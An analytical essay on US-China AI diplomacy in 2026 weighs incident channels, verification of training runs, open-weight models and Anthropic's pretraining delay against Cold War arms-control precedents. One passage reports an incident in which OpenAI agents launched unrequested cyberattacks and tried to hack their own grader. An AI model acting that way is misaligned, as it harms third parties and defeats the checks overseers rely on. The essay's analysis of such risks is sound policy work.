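Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Other outlets described a firmer agreement. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that the two leaders had agreed to work out joint safety measures, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails".

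The official Chinese account does not report such an agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes to Trump that the two countries coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The only new agreement in the article is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no mechanism for it.

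The Chinese government had used nearly the same words as Xi in a statement of its AI policy in October 2023, so his phrase was not a concession won in the talks. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. That position is compatible with wanting an understanding with China, but the two leaders did not write one down.

Bessent made the strongest claim the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview at length. Bessent then described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses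 a single target, while the second would let a commander order an operation and leave every strike within it to machines.

No written statement released after the talks includes either version, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the rule would work. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, because leaders often agree on things aloud that their officials leave out of written statements. But he was also listing the achievements of Trump's trip, and China has not confirmed his account. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, so they could have put a sentence about military AI in writing if all had wanted one.

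An unwritten promise can hold, as it did when the United States removed its missiles from Turkey within six months of Robert Kennedy's oral assurance. The Soviet Union could see that the missiles were gone, but China would find it much harder to tell whether an American weapon required human approval, because the difference may lie only in the weapon's software.

| Item | Where the wording comes from | Standing in early December 2026 |
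|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | One text, endorsed by both | Political commitment |
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Both governments' accounts | Political commitment |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments' lists | Announced; one session held, a second unconfirmed |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' lists | Announced; no sign that it is working |
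| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks and press reports | Reported only |
| Humans in military AI decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Reported only, by one side |

### Unofficial talks

Private contacts on AI began before official ones. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a dialogue on AI and national security. Its leading figures were John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of both governments.

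The closest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in England in October 2023. Western participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Chinese participants have included Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI. Under these, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. The participants cited Cold War cooperation between scientists as their precedent.

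These red lines could fill the gap in the incident channel, since a system found crossing one would be an obvious reason to send a warning. I know of no evidence that either government intends to use them this way. As with Pugwash, the participants' governments already listen to them, so similar language in official statements does not prove that the talks produced it.

The resemblance to Pugwash is weaker in two respects. Cold War scientists could settle some disputes with seismometers, but researchers do not yet agree on how to test whether an advanced AI system would escape human control. The physicists at Pugwash also did not own the bombs, whereas AI companies own their systems and compete with each other, so their employees have a commercial interest in the answer as well as a national one.

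### Trade, chips and suspicion

One objection is that the dialogue is a bargaining chip. Since AI is part of the trade talks, either government could exchange progress on safety for lower tariffs, or stop talking when trade goes badly. China has treated other contacts this way. It suspended several military channels and climate talks in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

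The Soviet Union also used the hotline as leverage at first by tying it to general disarmament, but once the line existed, it kept the line working through later crises. A channel that China might close to show displeasure would be least dependable in a crisis.

Each government has also suspected that talk of AI danger helps the other. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to benefit the United States. Amodei had given them some reason by arguing both that regulating advanced AI would need Chinese cooperation and that China must not become the dominant AI power. Bessent made a similar argument in his CNBC interview, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before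 the Shenzhen meeting, the American government had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

The two suspicions are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Trump feared that warnings would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, while Chinese critics feared that rules applying to everyone would leave the United States ahead. Both fears are reasonable objections to limits on building AI, but they are much weaker objections to a channel for warnings, because it does not slow anyone down.

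Bessent made a similar point when he said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He is right that such a rule need not favour either side if both keep it. Washington also kept competing with Moscow in missiles while negotiating over them, so the chip controls don't prove bad faith. But the sceptics are right that neither government has yet given anything up for AI safety, so the talks are weak evidence of how much either fears the technology. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

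## Which conditions hold for advanced AI

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, without either having to give anything up. Limits on what their companies may build would be much harder to agree on. None of the five conditions clearly holds for such limits today, although most hold for smaller agreements.

### Shared peril

Cold War leaders knew fairly clearly what they feared. Hiroshima had shown what one bomb could do to a city. In 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike, according to *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). No AI system has done harm on anything like that scale, and nobody can offer a comparable estimate. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who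 was Biden's national security adviser, notes that some people expect AI to take decades to spread, like a normal technology, while others think superintelligence is only a few years away.

The closest thing to a warning so far is an incident that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August 2026. A swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities might take over the internet. As recently as January, he had thought slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement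 de l'IA*). He changed his mind because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Many people in the industry share his alarm. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for the tools to slow automated AI research deliberately. Political leaders are less consistent. Early in 2025 Trump worried about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) takes as a sign that he understands the risk, but he later dismissed fears of extinction as a conspiracy. Xi says that AI must remain under human control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that China also judges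 AI by its effect on the security of the party, so Xi may not be thinking only of runaway AI.

Loss of control also differs from a missile attack because the danger can come from a country's own system. This should make restraint easier in one respect, because a country that stops alone still reduces its own risk, whereas a nuclear power that disarmed alone gained no such safety. Suppose two countries' AI programmes each carry an independent 10% risk of a disaster that ruins both countries. If both race, the total risk is 19% (1 − 0.9²). If only one stops, the risk falls to 10%.

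But leaders may trust their own engineers more than their rival's. An American president might put the risk from American laboratories at 2% and the risk from Chinese ones at 10%, which makes 11.8% in all. American restraint alone would then remove 1.8 percentage points of risk, and Chinese restraint alone would remove 9.8. A Chinese leader with the opposite beliefs would reach the opposite conclusion, so each would want the other to stop first, though both would still gain from stopping together. A president today can also hope that American companies will solve the problem of control in time, whereas no president in 1962 could hope that good American engineering would make Soviet missiles harmless. Like the confident leadership in the worked example, a leader with that hope may see little reason to sign.

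### Balanced effect

The test ban pushed nuclear testing underground and weakened neither side much. Countries would give up more by restraining AI, because the same systems produce wealth, scientific results and military power. Lonergan lists analysing intelligence, choosing targets and steering vehicles among the military uses, and quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Sullivan thinks the line between peaceful and military uses was fairly clear for nuclear technology, and that international inspectors have long experience of policing it. A single AI model, however, may help both to find a medicine and to make a weapon.

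The American lead makes a fair bargain harder to reach. Amodei's September essay called for coordination with China but also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) concludes that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently second. He thinks Washington must be ready to threaten Chinese trade to get a mutual deal.

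China objected to the test ban in 1963 on similar grounds, but it had no bomb then. Today its best models are only months behind the American ones. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* argues that the superpowers started to negotiate seriously only when the Soviet Union approached nuclear parity. This fits the limits on missiles, though not the hotline or the test ban. By that argument, now is a fairly promising time to negotiate. Brundage and Werner also expect the chip controls only to delay China. If they are right, the United States would be giving up an advantage it will lose anyway.

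Much depends on how valuable a short lead is. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. His doubt is reasonable for the AI of the past few years, but less convincing if AI now speeds up AI research, because the leader could then use a small advantage to build a larger one. Governments that believe this will see even a brief, equal pause as a risk, because a rival might benefit more from it.

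### Detectable cheating

Instruments abroad could detect debris from an atmospheric nuclear test, so neither superpower needed inspectors to police the 1963 ban. Training an AI model, which means using data to set the numbers that determine how it behaves, leaves no such debris. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and satellites can photograph the data centre that houses the chips. But from above, a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, just as a Soviet weapons plant could look like a vaccine factory.

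Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could check. For example, inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same on the outside. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for whether an AI system is dangerous. Researchers are trying to work out what a model's internal numbers mean, but experts do not yet accept the results as conclusive.

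Most proposals therefore concern the chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that chips should regularly save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could repeat a short stretch of it to check the result. If a developer has falsified 300 stretches and inspectors repeat a random 1% of all stretches, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch (1 − 0.99^300). A long training run thus gives inspectors far more chances to detect cheating than the few yearly visits that Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over, but only at sites they know about and with chips that nobody has tampered with.

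| What a rival needs to know | Proposed method | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellite photographs and power supplies | Works for large sites above ground |
| Who holds the advanced chips | Sales records, and chips that report their location | Partial, and smuggling weakens it |
| What the chips are computing | Saved snapshots, repeated calculations and sensors on cables | Research; no treaty uses it |
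| Whether a company keeps its safety promises | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Anthropic has begun; no rival government has such access |
| Whether a model would escape control | Tests and study of its internal workings | No accepted method |

Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking computing power and cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment is encouraging, but it came fourteen years after the two governments signed the treaty it was meant to help verify.

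Counting chips also reveals less about what developers can build as they learn to use chips more efficiently. Brundage and Werner note that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched several leading American models in early 2025 with a fraction of their computing power. A limit on computing power that seemed safe one year might allow a dangerous model a few years later.

The problem of spying would return too. Amodei calls evaluators inside companies the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But an evaluator with an employee's access would also see trade secrets. Chinese officials would suspect an American evaluator in a Beijing laboratory of spying, much as Khrushchev suspected Western inspectors.

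Violations would also have to be detected quickly. If American companies stopped and a Chinese company three months behind secretly carried on, it could catch up in about three months. A secret underground test changed the nuclear balance far less, so the superpowers could tolerate slower verification.

### Few necessary parties

Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that only the United States and China had the talent and computing capacity to train the most advanced models. That would make AI an easier case than nuclear weapons, which four countries had tested by 1963. But companies rather than the two governments build the models, and American companies compete with one another as well as with China. Leicht warns that if one major developer refuses to slow down, the danger remains almost as great. He also says the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

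Open-weight models make the problem worse. Anyone can download and run them, and their developers cannot take them back. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far they trail the best closed models, which their owners keep on their own computers. It calculates how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports another measure, by the research group Epoch AI, that gives an average lag of about four months.

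These figures compare general ability, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released. But if the pattern continues, in three or four months people around the world will be able to download models that match today's best public ones. The superpowers could ignore French and Chinese nuclear tests because a few bombs hardly affected a balance of thousands, but they would find it harder to ignore a freely available system only a few months behind their own.

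Few companies make the strongest open-weight models, and most of them are in the United States or China. An agreement between the two governments could cover these companies if each government passed laws at home, but neither has shown much interest in doing so. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. China has commercial reasons to keep publishing them. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that by September, Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models.

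### Leaders able to commit

In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*), but Trump had shown no interest in slowing it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and calls for new restrictions are growing. A president can set up an incident channel without Congress, but lasting limits on companies would need legislation, and a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Chinese leaders have to consider whether his successor would keep his promises.

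Xi faces no election and can give Chinese companies orders, so he could probably commit more easily if he wanted to. He has not yet shown that he does, but Singer thinks China's hostility to a slowdown reflects the current rivalry and may change as Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. Even then, progress is likely to be slow. Sullivan says the single sentence on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China was reluctant to differ publicly from Russia.

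### Anthropic's delay and the Soviet halt of 1958

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Anthropic did this without waiting for anyone else, and no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones.

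The closest Cold War parallel is the Soviet nuclear test halt of March 1958. The Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so the Soviets gave up little by halting and gained good propaganda. The halt lasted only until the autumn, but it helped bring about the Geneva talks and Eisenhower's offer to stop testing too.

Critics suspect that Anthropic's timing is convenient as well. In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the industry should not police itself. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post later asked whether the company had just finished training one set of models and would have turned to other work anyway. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic faked a delay it had announced so publicly, an employee would probably reveal it. Outsiders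 could check the Soviet halt with instruments, but they have to take Anthropic's word unless the evaluators it has begun to admit can confirm the delay.

Anthropic's sacrifice may be large or tiny, depending on the measure. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day lag Raschka found for the best open-weight model. But the company's research continues, and Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. In his model, the 14-day wait would do more, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

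The 1958 halt mattered because the other side reciprocated. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's September essay, but by early December no competitor appeared to have announced a matching delay. Fudan University in Shanghai has published a summary of a report concluding that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause with effective verification. The commenter RogerDearnaley explains why a company might reasonably refuse to stop alone. If fast development has an 80% chance of going well under a careful company and a 60% chance under others, a careful company that drops out makes disaster more likely. This argument depends on the company's own judgement of how careful it is, and its competitors can make the same argument.

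In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research at once to show China that it is serious, then try hard for a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. This plan is closer to what Khrushchev did in 1958 and Gorbachev in 1985. Reagan never joined Gorbachev's halt, so this kind of signal can fail too.

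### Is the nuclear analogy any use?

Defenders of the analogy rely mainly on the fact that enemies cooperated. Kissinger and Allison argue that even rivals racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions found "islands of shared interests". Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for using the analogy: the dangers are of similar size, the nuclear record is the longest one of hostile powers building verification together, and people who work on AI already know the basic ideas. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points to graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small concession and waits for the other to match it. Kennedy did something like this in June 1963, when he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained.

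Writers who draw lessons from Cold War agreements also point out how AI differs. Kissinger and Allison say that private companies lead the work on AI, that its products are digital and hard to count, and that it moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. Sullivan adds that the danger may come from terrorists or the AI itself, as well as from states. ChinaTalk says that a new Cold War weapon usually took a decade to reach the forces, while new AI capabilities arrive a few months apart. The test ban took almost five years to negotiate. By Mozilla's estimates, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would double at least ten times in that period if the trend lasted, so a treaty written at the start would probably regulate the wrong systems by the time it was signed.

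Kissinger and Allison also claim that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The ABM Treaty is a partial exception, since both superpowers did without nationwide missile defences for thirty years. But they kept the right to do research, and under the test ban they continued to develop nuclear weapons through underground tests. Cold War agreements restricted what governments deployed and where they tested, but seldom what they could develop. A general halt to AI would go further than those agreements did.

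Yang thinks the hotline suits only part of the problem, because a handful of states keep nuclear arsenals in known places under a chain of command, while AI models spread through markets and downloads. He wants governments to treat AI risk like a pathogen and build an early-warning system. The comparison has clear merits. A new disease can appear anywhere without anyone intending it, and countries that dislike each other still gain from hearing about it early. International health rules already require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Such reports do not make any country stronger than another, and a warning system is useful even if some countries stay out.

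Governments have sometimes hidden outbreaks because they feared travel bans and embarrassment. A company whose system had escaped its control would have similar motives for silence. Growing a disease also does not make a country richer, so comparing AI to disease helps little with the hardest question, how to restrain something that each side wants.

The Biological Weapons Convention may be the most useful precedent, since biotechnology, like AI, has many peaceful uses. Without verification, which the convention also lacked, an agreement to limit AI training would be just as easy to break in secret.

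### What the conditions favour now

The table applies the five conditions to possible agreements between the United States and China, on the evidence of late 2026.

| Agreement | Shared peril | Balanced effect | Detectable cheating | Few necessary parties | Leaders able to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Joint statement on human control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
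| Ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on publishing models that help make biological weapons | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Waiting period before new models do AI research | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| General halt to more capable AI | Doubtful | No | No | No | No |

The first three agreements can work without much verification because neither government gains by cheating. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without orders, and a government that ignored its own incident channel would lose warnings it might need. Lonergan calls such steps confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that they leave the balance of power in AI unchanged. For the same reason, they would do little to make AI systems safer.

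Each government could check the other's compliance with a ban on publishing dangerous models, because publication is public. If a company released the weights of a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the other government could download it and test it the same day. But the two sides would have to agree on the test, and China might see the ban as an attack on its most successful AI exports. A ban limited to a few capabilities that both governments fear would be easier to accept than a ban on all open-weight models.

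Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. An international version would be very hard to police, because the forbidden work happens on a company's own computers. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, the agreements that are possible now would not be enough to make the risk that small.

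Several developments could make stronger agreements possible. A frightening AI accident might prompt an agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis prompted the hotline, particularly if it harmed both countries and nobody could blame an enemy. It could also speed up the race, as the Soviet Union responded to Cuba with a long missile build-up as well as a treaty. Governments could start testing verification methods on each other's data centres before they need them, as the seismologists did in Kazakhstan and Nevada. American laws binding American companies would address the Chinese complaint that Washington wants only others to slow down. Washington might also have to offer something in return, such as easier access to chips, although this would shrink the lead that makes Americans feel safe enough to bargain.

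### The limits of the comparison

Cold War cases are weak evidence about how likely such agreements are. The eleven agreements and proposals scored earlier nearly all depended on the same two governments, so they are not independent trials. The Cuban missile crisis happened once in four decades of rivalry, so nobody can say how often such a crisis would lead to a hotline.

The Cold War cases are evidence against the claim that ideological rivals can never cooperate, since one kept agreement is enough to refute it. But they cannot show that the same methods will work for AI, and they are least informative about loss of control. Neither superpower had to fear that its own missiles would form plans, copy themselves or deceive the officers guarding them, so the Cold War offers almost no evidence of how governments behave when the danger may come from their own side.
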